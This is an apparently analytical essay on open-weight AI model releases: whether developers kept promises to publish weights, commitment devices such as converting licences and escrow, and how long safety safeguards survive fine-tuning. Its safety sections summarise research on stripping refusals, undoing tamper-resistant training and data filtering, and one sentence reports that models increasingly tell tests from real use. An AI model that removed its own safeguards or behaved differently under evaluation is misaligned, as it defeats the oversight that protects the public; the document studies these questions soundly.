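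Openness in one generation is poor evidence about the next. An incumbent that makes a model fully open because it expects to lose a customer may become more restrictive once that customer has learned enough to be worth keeping. A promise of continued openness is hardest to believe at that point. Downstream firms can partly protect themselves by keeping their tests, data and tools usable with several models, which also gives them a better fallback if the promised weights don't arrive.

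### Arrangements that could bind a developer

Software companies can publish source code under a restrictive licence that becomes an open source licence on a set date, which leaves no later decision to make. Users already have the code, so the company doesn't have to do anything on that date, and it can't change its mind about that version.

Whitacre (2024), in *Now's The Time For Delayed Open Source*, traces delayed open source licensing back to early programs such as Ghostscript and Qt. MariaDB, a database company, later created the *Business Source License*, which requires a "change date" and a "change licence" that takes effect on that date. The change licence must be compatible with version 2 or later of the GPL, a common open source licence. Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, adopted delayed licensing in 2019. One of its licences, the *Business Software License*, would switch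 to the standard Apache 2.0 licence on April 15, 2024. Sentry's newer Functional Source License always converts after two years.

Whitacre points out that the conversion would go ahead even if Sentry did not survive. He also reports that outsiders' share of code changes stayed at about 3.4% after the switch, though employees had always written nearly all of Sentry's code. This is Sentry's account of its own licence, and the company also funded the main survey of the subject, the Open Source Initiative's *Delayed Open Source Publication* (2024).

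A model developer could use the same kind of licence. Moonshot, for instance, could let K3's extra clause for large hosts expire on a named date. It would keep its hosting income while the model was new, and hosts could plan for the day the clause lapsed. Two years would probably be too long, since a model can lose most of its commercial value within months. A converting licence makes a promise of better terms credible for weights that people already have, but it doesn't make a promise to publish private weights more credible.

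A developer could back its promise by placing its finished weights in escrow with an independent agent, who would have instructions to publish them on a set date. Alternatively, it could let everyone download an encrypted copy in advance and deposit only the key. The agent would have to test the file, because otherwise the developer could deposit a weaker model than the one it had announced. The developer also mustn't be able to cancel the instructions or pay the agent to ignore them. Escrow suits a finished model due in a few weeks, but it can't support a road map for next year, because a developer can't deposit a model it hasn't trained.

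A contract with customers could cover releases further in the future. Choi and colleagues note that software companies often can't describe future features precisely enough for a court to enforce a promise to deliver them. Publication is easier to define, since a contract can name a date and a licence, but quality is harder. A developer could comply by publishing a small or outdated model, so the contract would also need to set minimum scores on agreed tests.

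The penalty in such a contract can be smaller if the developer also has a reputation to protect. In the repeated game, a developer with no future to protect gains 7 by breaking its promise, so the penalty must be at least 7. If b is 0.5, the developer values future trust enough that a penalty of 4 is enough. Even weaker commitments can have some effect, at least on prices. *The Strength of Weak Commitments* finds that a manufacturer can substantially raise its profit by announcing a price in advance, even if changing it later would cost very little, because the announcement helps it get better terms from suppliers.

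No major model developer appears to have backed a public release date with escrow, a penalty or a licence that converts to open terms. Private contracts may contain penalties that outsiders can't see. Moonshot gave a firm date for K3's weights but offered nothing if it missed that date. Elon Musk was less specific, saying that xAI would open Grok 3 "in about 6 months" (Outlook Business, *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*).

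Developers have a good reason to avoid binding themselves completely, because they may need to hold the weights back if late tests show that the model is dangerous. A contract could make an exception for safety, but the developer usually runs those tests and could use the exception to escape a promise that had become expensive. Customers would have more reason to trust the exception if an outside evaluator decided when it applied.

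## Have developers kept their promises to release weights?

Nobody could penalize Moonshot or xAI for missing a release date, so the best evidence about such promises is what developers did when the date came. Between March 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta made at least nine public statements that particular weights were coming. Eight of them led to a downloadable model, but in four of those cases the model came late or gave users less than they had reason to expect.

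In the table, "kept on changed terms" means the weights came out on time but with a narrower licence or fewer features than the developer had announced. "Broken" means the date passed months ago and the developer has neither published the weights nor set a new date.

| Model | Promise made | Due | Weights out | What users got | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-oss | March 2025 | June, then mid-July 2025 | August 5, 2025 | Two models, Apache 2.0 licence | Kept late |
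| Mistral Large 3 | May 2025, as a hint | "Next few weeks" | December 2025 | Full model, Apache 2.0 licence | Kept late, if a hint counts |
| xAI Grok 3 | August 2025 | About February 2026 | Apparently not yet | Nothing | Broken |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | July 2026 | July 27, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | Full model, custom licence | Kept on changed terms |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | August 2, 2026 | The next week | Within a week | Text-only version | Kept on changed terms |
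| Meta Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | "Soon" | August 2026 | Small model, Apache 2.0 licence | Kept |
| Meta Muse Spark | August 2026 | "Soon" | October 15, 2026 | Large model, conditions for big hosts | Kept |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 6, 2026 | October 31, 2026 | October 29, 2026 | Improved version of the preview | Kept |
| Alibaba's smaller Qwen4 models | November 16, 2026 | "Soon" | First one by December 4, 2026 | One model so far | Open |

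### Meta changed course twice

In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that giving models away costs Meta less than it would cost a company whose business is selling access to them. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed platform, as it had depended on Apple's phones. These reasons were more useful to a downstream firm than a bare promise, because they explained why Meta would still want to publish its models later. But his reasons could change, and in a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that more powerful systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

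Meta's releases had already slowed down by then. RedMonk measured the time between a model's announcement and the release of its weights. Meta released Llama 2's weights the same day it announced the model, released Llama 3.1's after 96 days, and never released those of Llama 4 Behemoth, which it had previewed in April 2025. Behemoth isn't in the table because Meta set no public date for it, but many people expected the weights because Meta had published the other Llama 4 models.

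Muse Spark came out in April 2026 as a closed model. In early August Meta announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Spark, and said its weights were coming soon. Before releasing them, Meta said the weights of a newer version of Spark were coming soon too. It released Glimmer's weights that month, and CNA reported the release of Spark's weights on October 15. The open version of Spark has 816 billion parameters and can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, so a firm that fine-tunes it can run it fairly cheaply instead of paying a host. However, its licence sets conditions for large hosting businesses, as K3's does.

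A firm that relied on Zuckerberg's 2024 letter would have been wrong about Meta's decision in April 2026, and Meta had changed that decision by October. Meta did not break a promise that had a set date in either case. Its general statements about openness did not reliably predict whether it would release the weights of its next model, but its two short announcements that named a model turned out to be true.

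### OpenAI was late and xAI has not delivered

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March 2025 that the company would release an open-weight language model, its first since GPT-2, in the coming months. OpenAI aimed for June, then moved the release to later in the summer. In July, days before the new date, Altman postponed it again for more safety tests. OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models on August 5, about three weeks after the second target date.

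Outsiders can't easily check a reason like Altman's. The harmful fine-tuning tests that OpenAI published fit his account, but nobody outside the company knows how much of the delay was needed for those tests. RedMonk thinks that safety reviews explained most such delays in the early days and that commercial motives are now a much more likely explanation.

Of these promises, xAI's promise to release Grok 3 is the only one clearly broken. When xAI published Grok 2.5's weights in August 2025, Elon Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months. In early February 2026, as that date approached, someone asked on X whether xAI would open-source Grok 3, and Musk replied "Yes". TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) described this as fulfilling the August pledge, but Musk had only repeated it. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Model To Be Open Sourced by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026)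 more accurately presented the release as still to come.

In July 2026 xAI did release the code of its programming assistant, Grok Build. According to Infobae's *Elon Musk libera la herramienta de programación de Grok* (2026), this was mainly a response to privacy complaints, after researchers found that the tool had been copying users' entire code repositories to cloud servers without clear consent. Infobae's list of what xAI published includes the assistant's main loop, tools, interface and extensions, but no model weights. As of early December 2026, more than nine months after the date Musk gave, xAI doesn't appear to have released Grok 3. If xAI released it now, the promise would count as "kept late", but the model would be of little use to anyone who had waited for it.

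This seems more likely to reflect how little xAI has to gain from publishing a model as old as Grok 3 than a temptation to keep a valuable model private. Grok 3 dates from February 2025, and xAI had moved on to Grok 4.5 by July 2026. The reputation threshold in the repeated game rests on the assumption that a developer gains something each time it keeps its word. If it gains almost nothing, even a small amount of work can be enough to make it put off keeping a promise.

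If xAI does release Grok 3's weights, the licence will probably restrict how firms can use them. Musk called Grok 2.5 "open source", but The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that the model's licence requires commercial users to follow xAI's guidelines and forbids using the model to train other large AI models.

### On time, but not always as announced

Moonshot published K3's weights on the day it had named, but under a custom licence. The Indian Express reports that the company had promised an open-source licence at launch, though the launch page gave only the date. Moonshot kept its promise in full unless that report is right.

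The difference doesn't matter to a bank that runs K3 for its own staff, but it matters a lot to a large hosting company, which can't sell access to the model without a separate agreement. Makers of consumer products can use K3 without asking, but must display its name if they have more than 100 million monthly users or take in more than $20 million a month.

Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8-Max on August 2, six days after Moonshot released K3's weights. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks with 2.4 trillion parameters*, Alibaba planned to publish the weights the next week, and it did. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that no earlier model in the Max tier, Alibaba's largest, had downloadable weights. But the published version handled only text, although the model Alibaba had unveiled could also interpret images. The licence for the 2.4-trillion-parameter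 model also restricts commercial use, while a 27-billion-parameter version came with the standard Apache 2.0 licence.

On November 16 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, though only one earlier Max model had been open. Alibaba broke no promise. Its press release, quoted in TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*, said that "open-weight, smaller-scale models" from the series would come soon, but gave no names, sizes, licence or date. The first, a model with 35 billion parameters, about a seventieth as many as Qwen4-Max, was out by December 4, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Alibaba promised several models, so it has yet to keep the rest of that promise. A firm that took the open Max release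 in August as a policy for Max models would have had to change its plans after three and a half months.

Mistral, a French developer, is the clearest recent example of a developer keeping its promise. On October 6, as it opened a paid preview of its Large 4 model, Mistral wrote, "We will release the weights by the end of the month." It released them on October 29, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The released model was also better than the preview, because Mistral had trained it for three more weeks. The extra training raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer's command line, from 28% to 41% and cut the text it generated by 30%.

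Even a welcome change like this creates extra work for firms that prepared early, because results from the preview no longer describe the model they will run. Comparing the two versions can also be confusing. Mistral reported 49.8% on a combined coding index for the preview and 48% for the improved model, although the improved model scored 13 points higher on Terminal-Bench, one of the tests in that index. The independent tester that produces the index had scored the preview privately before launching its new test setup, so the two totals may not be comparable.

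Mistral's earlier record is harder to judge. In May 2025 it launched Mistral Medium 3 without publishing the weights, but said it was working on "something 'large' over the next few weeks" and was excited to "'open' up what's to come" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The next open model named Large was Large 3, which European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* dates to December, about seven months later. If this was a promise, Mistral kept it very late. With Large 3, Mistral announced that a reasoning version was "coming soon", which is too vague to set a deadline.

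### What the punctual releases had in common

The weights for K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Large 4 all came out on time. Each developer had named the model and promised its weights less than four weeks ahead, and already offered the model to customers through an API. Where developers released weights late or not at all, they had promised them further ahead or without a firm date.

The record supports trusting near release dates, but it doesn't show that short deadlines make developers more honest. A company that names a day two weeks away has probably already finished the model and decided to publish it. Its announcement mostly reports that decision, and can be informative even if the company would face no penalty for breaking its word. Over six months, new managers, new competitors and new models can give a company reasons to break its promise. Few promises become inconvenient within two weeks, so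 the record is little evidence of whether developers keep the ones that do.

Grok 3 helps to separate these factors a little. xAI had been offering the model for months when Musk promised to release its weights, and it still missed the date. Naming a finished model therefore doesn't guarantee that the developer will release it on time. But with only one such case, it is impossible to tell whether the long deadline or the developer was to blame. Naming the model does at least make a missed promise easy to see, whereas almost any release would satisfy a promise of unnamed "smaller-scale models".

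Having other sources of income to pay for open releases doesn't explain which companies kept publishing. Meta has advertising income and Alibaba has a cloud business, yet both kept a flagship model closed in 2026. Moonshot and Mistral depend much more on their models and published theirs on time. Whether customers are paying for the openness itself may matter more. Mistral sells "sovereign AI", meaning models that governments and companies can run and control themselves, so its customers would notice at once if it withheld Large 4. Alibaba can sell Qwen4-Max through its own cloud to people who never intended to download it.

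Companies' general views on the economics of open weights are an even weaker guide to what they will release. RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, as saying of open-weight models in December 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." A year later Amazon published Ergo, an open-weight model.

Rivals' releases seem to encourage developers to publish weights without forcing them to. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* presents Alibaba's August release as an answer to K3. In November, however, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model less than two weeks after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro. Qwen4-Max wasn't clearly stronger than Moonshot's model. The two were almost level on DeepSWE, a coding test, at 75.7 and 75.5, and Moonshot's was well ahead on Terminal-Bench, at 67.2 to 48.5. This doesn't fit well with the idea that developers close a model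 when it becomes too good to give away. Perhaps Alibaba expected its cloud customers to pay for Qwen4-Max anyway, because of its price or because they already used Alibaba's other services.

RedMonk also says that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers have often taken a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. OpenAI took 127 days, which fits that pattern, and Mistral took 23, which is closer to the Chinese firms. The difference may reflect business strategy rather than nationality, and Qwen4-Max is already an exception to the Chinese pattern.

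### What firms did while they waited

Some firms did substantial work with models before the weights were released. During the preview of Large 4, Mistral had cybersecurity companies test it in realistic settings and gave vetted partners and state authorities a version with fewer restrictions. The consulting firm Booz Allen ran the model on its own benchmark for finding security flaws in source code and praised the option to customise it for clients with strict rules about where their data may go. Mistral chose Booz Allen's comments for its launch page, so they are weak evidence about the typical customer, but they do show that one firm tested the model partly for a use that would be fully possible only with the promised weights.

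Mozilla's September 2026 ranking of leading models has a separate category for weights that developers have promised but not released.

Most of the remaining evidence concerns access to open-weight models in general. In late July 2026, soon after K3's launch, the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded with a public letter against restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of the week. They clearly wanted to keep their access, but the letter doesn't show whether any of them had delayed a contract because they expected K3's weights. A ban would also have hurt companies even if the developer they relied on had kept its promise.

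In Mozilla's survey, 50% of developers used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones. Developers who use both already have a fallback if promised weights don't arrive.

### How far nine promises can be trusted as a guide

Developers met all three near-term deadlines, but even if they kept only 37% of such promises, they would have a one-in-twenty chance of keeping three in a row. A firm that initially treated every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely should now expect the next promise of this kind to be kept with 80% probability, which is above the 50% at which waiting became worthwhile in the earlier example. But this calculation assumes that the three cases were independent and that the next one resembles them. Moonshot and Alibaba were competing with each other at the time, and all three companies had built their reputations partly on open releases.

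The 80% also refers only to the release date. Of those three releases, all but Large 4 had a narrower licence or a missing feature, so a firm that needs particular terms should use a lower figure. It can improve its chances by asking the developer to specify the licence and supported inputs along with the date.

The sample leaves out promises that nobody noticed. Large releases get headlines, but quietly dropped models may not, so failures are probably easier to miss than successes. The six developers are also among the best known in the field, so they have more to lose by breaking a promise than a start-up that may soon close. The totals can also depend on how vague promises are scored. If Meta's "soon" meant within a month, Muse Spark was late, and if Mistral's hint of May 2025 was enthusiasm rather than a promise, there was one fewer late delivery.

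## Which safety promises survive fine-tuning?

A developer fulfills its promise to release a model when it puts the weights online, but its promises about safeguards only start to matter then. The developer chooses the safeguards first, and each person who downloads the model can then decide whether removing them is worth the effort.

### How long a safeguard deters

Suppose a misuser would gain 20 from a model without its safeguard, and removing the safeguard costs 100 in computing time, skilled work and suitable data on the day of release. The misuser then has no reason to remove it. But if the cost halves every year, because computing gets cheaper and methods spread, it falls to 50 after one year and 25 after two. After about 2.3 years it drops below 20, and removing the safeguard becomes worthwhile.

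A closed-model developer could strengthen the safeguard each year and bring the cost back to 100. The cost would never fall below 50, so this misuser would never attack. An open-weight developer can put a better safeguard in its next version, but it cannot strengthen the safeguard in copies people have already downloaded.

| Misuser's gain | Years of deterrence if undoing costs 100 at release | Years if it costs 1,000 |
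|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 7.6 |

Making the safeguard ten times as expensive to undo adds only 3.3 years, whatever the misuser stands to gain.

The gain can shrink too. A model that finds software flaws is worth less to an attacker once defenders have used similar models to fix those flaws. If the gain also halved every year, the cost would stay at five times the gain and the safeguard would hold forever. Knowledge about pathogens probably goes out of date much more slowly, so a safeguard against biological misuse has to last longer.

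The example favors the developer by treating each misuser separately. Someone who would gain 150 can undo the safeguard on the first day and upload the result, which everyone else can then use with almost no effort. This already happens with refusals. OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that "uncensored" versions of many open models are publicly available. A user who can't remove a safeguard may only need to find a copy without one. The developer therefore has to deter the most motivated person who is able to remove the safeguard and willing to share the result.

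In another respect, the developer's task is easier than the example suggests, because a safeguard only has to last until misusers can get the same ability elsewhere. If, after six months, a rival publishes an equally capable model without safeguards, the remaining 1.8 years of deterrence add no protection.

### What refusals and tamper-resistant training leave behind

The cost of undoing a safeguard depends largely on what is still in the weights.

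| Safeguard | What stays in the weights | How it has held up |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The harmful knowledge and the ability to use it | OpenAI's researchers cut refusals to nearly 0% |
| Training designed to resist tampering | Much of the knowledge, in a form that is harder to reach | Testers usually undid it within a few hundred steps |
| Removing hazardous material from training data | General skills, but little of the specific knowledge | It resisted 10,000 steps in small models |

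(A step is one round of adjustments to the weights.)

Developers train refusals by rewarding the model for declining harmful requests, which changes its responses much more than its abilities. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper on training data, opens with a passage from Jain and colleagues (2023), who compare the effect of fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around capabilities that are still there. Wallace and colleagues found the same with gpt-oss. They produced a version that almost never refused unsafe requests but kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

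Tamper-resistant training is meant to disrupt a model's knowledge of harmful topics. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its internal signals are scrambled on harmful topics but stay the same on harmless ones. Another, latent adversarial training, disturbs those signals during training and teaches the model to behave safely anyway.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reviewed earlier tests of such methods in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) and concluded that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undid them. In a 2025 comparison by Che and colleagues, circuit breaking resisted tampering best, while TAR, a method designed specifically to make safeguards hard to remove, did badly. Two teams found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and also made the model's ordinary writing worse, so a developer using it would give up quality for little protection.

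Circuit breaking can also fail when nobody is attacking it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned protected models on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia text not focused on biology, and the protection quickly stopped working. In the deterrence example, a follower considers whether undoing the safeguard is worthwhile before doing so, so the example doesn't cover accidents like this.

### Removing the knowledge before training

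O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the dangerous material. Their team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on the full training data and the others on versions without certain biology texts.

The filter had up to two stages. A program searched every document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and flagged about 8% of the main training data. For the strictest model, the researchers removed every flagged document. For another model, they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless, which cut the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. The classifier added less than 1% to the training computation.

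The team tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological weapons. The questions are harmless in themselves, but a model that can answer them probably has some dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, while guessing among four options should score 25%. So the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. It also made a harder version of 1,076 questions in which a model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their general abilities did not appear to decline.

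The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text it had filtered out. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as the tamper-resistant methods had withstood. Fine-tuning on WikiText, which had defeated circuit breaking, had no effect on them.

An attack with ten times as many steps isn't ten times as expensive. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would probably cost no more than a few hundred dollars to rent. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands.

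They think the data would be harder to get. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they estimate that good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need substantial help from experts. Needing experts is a better deterrent than needing computing power, since computing gets cheaper each year and experts' time doesn't. But a dataset is as easy to copy as model weights, so once one attacker has assembled it, others may get it free. Capable AI models might also help to write it.

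One weakness of filtering, which more filtering wouldn't fix, is that a model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models the scientific abstracts that contained the answers. The filtered models answered well despite lacking the facts themselves. Someone could therefore misuse a filtered model by connecting it to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that people who can find the right document don't gain much from a model that interprets it for them. This is reasonable for a small model that answers one question at a time, but less convincing for a model that can search for weeks, combine hundreds of papers and plan experiments.

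Circuit breaking helped against supplied documents, and models with both protections generally resisted attacks best. None withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology in the last phase of training. They expected this to give more protection than filtering alone, but the false texts often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect that the texts, though wrong, made the models more familiar with biology in general and better at guessing.

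Filtering also doesn't work equally well for every kind of harm. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because abuse requires no special knowledge, whereas a laboratory technique depends on precise facts found in relatively few documents. If they are right, filtering can support a promise that a model lacks certain scientific knowledge, but it can do little to support a promise that a model will be polite or refuse to help with fraud.

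Model size is the largest uncertainty. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as these models, which O'Brien and colleagues deliberately trained only until they could answer half of the original WMDP-Bio questions. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from related science, and experiments at this scale can't rule that out.

### Testing what an attacker could do

A developer can assume that a safeguard will fail and measure the result. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. This is backward induction in practice, because the developer starts from the attacker's best move.

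Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They removed the larger gpt-oss model's refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI didn't release the modified versions.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could raise the model to OpenAI's "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It also examines whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology. For the first question, OpenAI estimated the absolute level of risk by comparing the model with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below High. For the second, it estimated marginal risk,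 meaning the risk a release adds to what other available models and tools already make possible, by comparing the model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Tests | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Level with the best or slightly ahead on three, clearly ahead on one |
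| Biology, four tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Hacking competitions | Worse | Not compared |
| Break-ins to simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. One of the biology tests asks for written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts score about 20%. The gpt-oss model that OpenAI released scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored higher than the experts. Even the modified version fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, so the limit there was a real lack of ability.

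The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. Its gain on professional-level competition problems was within the margin of error, and it would need an estimated 367 attempts per problem to solve three quarters of them. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising approaches, which training on hacking problems didn't fix.

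The study also offers evidence on data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology material in gpt-oss's training data, but not in that of o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well on biology. Halving is much weaker filtering than O'Brien and colleagues used. If a fact appears in 1,000 documents, removing half of them still leaves 500. A developer that says it "reduced" hazardous data has therefore promised very little unless it also reports what the model can still do.

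OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to release. The margin in biology may have been thin, though. In July 2025, only weeks before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a closed product that it treated as High in biology and chemistry.

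Wallace and colleagues probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to existing risks, because they didn't give the rival open-weight models the same malicious training. But they also used fairly simple tools and small sets of training data, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so pre-release testing in general could miss dangerous abilities.

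Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of judging each release only by the danger it adds. Suppose every developer may publish a model up to 4 points more dangerous than the best open-weight model available. Ten releases in a row could then raise the level of danger by 40 points, even though each developer truthfully reported a small increase. The comparison therefore needs an absolute limit as well, and the question is then whether a developer would withhold a model that exceeded it.

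### Two releases from autumn 2026

Meta gave extra safety training to Muse Spark Open, the version of Spark whose weights it published in October 2026. The Free Press Journal, citing a PyTorch blog post, reports that the aim was to make the model harder to misuse when run without external guardrails. A company that hosts a closed model can screen what users send and what the model returns, but a downloaded copy comes without those filters, so more of the protection has to be in the weights.

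Extra training of this kind can make an unmodified copy safer, but the tests of refusals and tamper-resistant methods give little reason to expect that its effects would survive fine-tuning. Meta did at least take a specific step for the open version. But Özcan and colleagues observed that when Meta released the Llama 4 models in 2025, it published no assessment of them against its own safety framework.

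Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing hacking material from its training but keeping general programming. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the material had been in the later stages of training, both in the text the model learned from and in the tasks it practised on. The table shows Moonshot's comparison of the model with an unrestricted version on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and adds the predecessor's score.

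| Model | Score on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Predecessor | 33% |
| K3.1 Pro without the restrictions | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as published | 81% |

The predecessor's score comes from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing hacking skills doubled the share of problems the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of its improvement over the earlier model. Hacking ability still rose by 48 points between the two models Moonshot published.

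K3.1 Pro is also a weaker case of filtering than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch without the unwanted text. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes Moonshot's model as built on the same base as K3 and different mainly in its later training, so it probably retains anything the base had learned about hacking. Moonshot mostly removed practice at hacking, which an attacker with suitable exercises might be able to replace. Moonshot compared only two versions that it trained itself, so its results don't show how much of the lost 9.5 points an attacker could recover.

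Adding hacking practice did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking ability, and removing it reduced K3.1 Pro's only moderately. The models and tests were different, but both results make sense if hacking ability comes mostly from general skill at programming and at completing long tasks. Customers pay for those skills, so a developer has a strong reason to keep them. It can remove the specialised material fairly easily, but removing much more of the danger would make the model worse at ordinary work.

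The restrictions also hurt defenders. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports Moonshot's argument that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. An organisation that uses K3.1 Pro for this will miss some flaws that the unrestricted version would have found.

Moonshot described its purpose as "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier includes closed models, and the UK AI Security Institute has put open-weight models four to seven months behind, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A developer several months behind can therefore keep this promise while publishing the strongest hacking model anyone has ever been able to download. OpenAI set itself a harder comparison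 for biology when it asked whether gpt-oss would advance what open-weight models could do.

Outsiders would also struggle to verify a breach. Anyone can test the published K3.1 Pro, but Moonshot kept the unrestricted version private, so nobody else can directly measure the effect of the removal. Locating the frontier is difficult even for governments. NIST, the US standards agency, based its estimate of K3's hacking ability on a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so that estimate was less certain than its estimates for other models. Schelling advised leaving as little room for interpretation as possible, but a promise that refers to the frontier leaves the developer a good deal.

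### Claims that can stay true after release

A developer's promise that its model refuses harmful requests can stay true of every unmodified copy, and that may be enough for a bank that runs the model unmodified. A firm that fine-tunes the model has to test the refusals again, and the public can't rely on them to stop someone who wants to misuse it.

A developer's statement that it tested modified versions and found a certain level of risk describes past work. If it was true at release, later fine-tuning can't make it false, but conclusions drawn from it can go out of date. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker with a budget of a million dollars or more could not raise gpt-oss's overall performance above o3's. Better training methods and tools could let someone get more out of the same weights today, so the conclusion that gpt-oss is below the High threshold gets weaker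 each year. The conclusion that gpt-oss adds little to what people can already get is probably better supported now, because developers have since published much stronger open-weight models.

A statement about filtering, such as "We removed this material before training," falls somewhere in between. It also stays true after release, but it only describes what the developer put into training. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Without a test of modified versions, a reader can't tell whether a developer's filtering was similar to that in *Deep Ignorance* or only removed half the biology texts.

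The most useful safety promise would state the date of the tests, the attacker's assumed budget, the comparison models and the scores after modification. A developer could also promise to repeat the tests every year with newer methods and publish the results. As with any maintenance promise, the developer would need a reason to keep paying for the tests, but it could keep its word whatever other people did to their copies of the model.

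Repeating the tests could warn defenders, though it wouldn't bring any copies back. In the deterrence example, defenders expect undoing the safeguard to cost 50 after a year, which leaves about sixteen more months before the misuser who gains 20 finds an attack worthwhile. If a new test shows that the cost is already 25 because it is halving every six months, they have about two more months.

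## Can a licence bind people who already hold the weights?

A developer that cannot make a harmful use technically difficult can still forbid it in the licence, and can also use the licence to require large companies to pay. But the user already has the weights, so the terms matter only if the user expects to lose something by ignoring them. That depends on whether the developer would notice and sue, and on what a court would enforce.

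### What the licences allow

Permissive licences let anyone use, change and sell a model, as long as copies keep the licence text and notices. Some, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, were written for ordinary software. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports shared software projects, wrote a permissive licence for AI models called OpenMDW. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, OpenMDW grants database and trade secret rights as well as copyright and patent rights, because nobody is sure which of these apply to weights.

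Custom commercial licences, such as Moonshot's for K3 and Meta's for Muse Spark Open, mostly target large companies. Both use a $20 million threshold. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a business with yearly revenue above that amount, counting affiliates, must notify Meta and sign a separate licence before selling access to the model. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls Moonshot's threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

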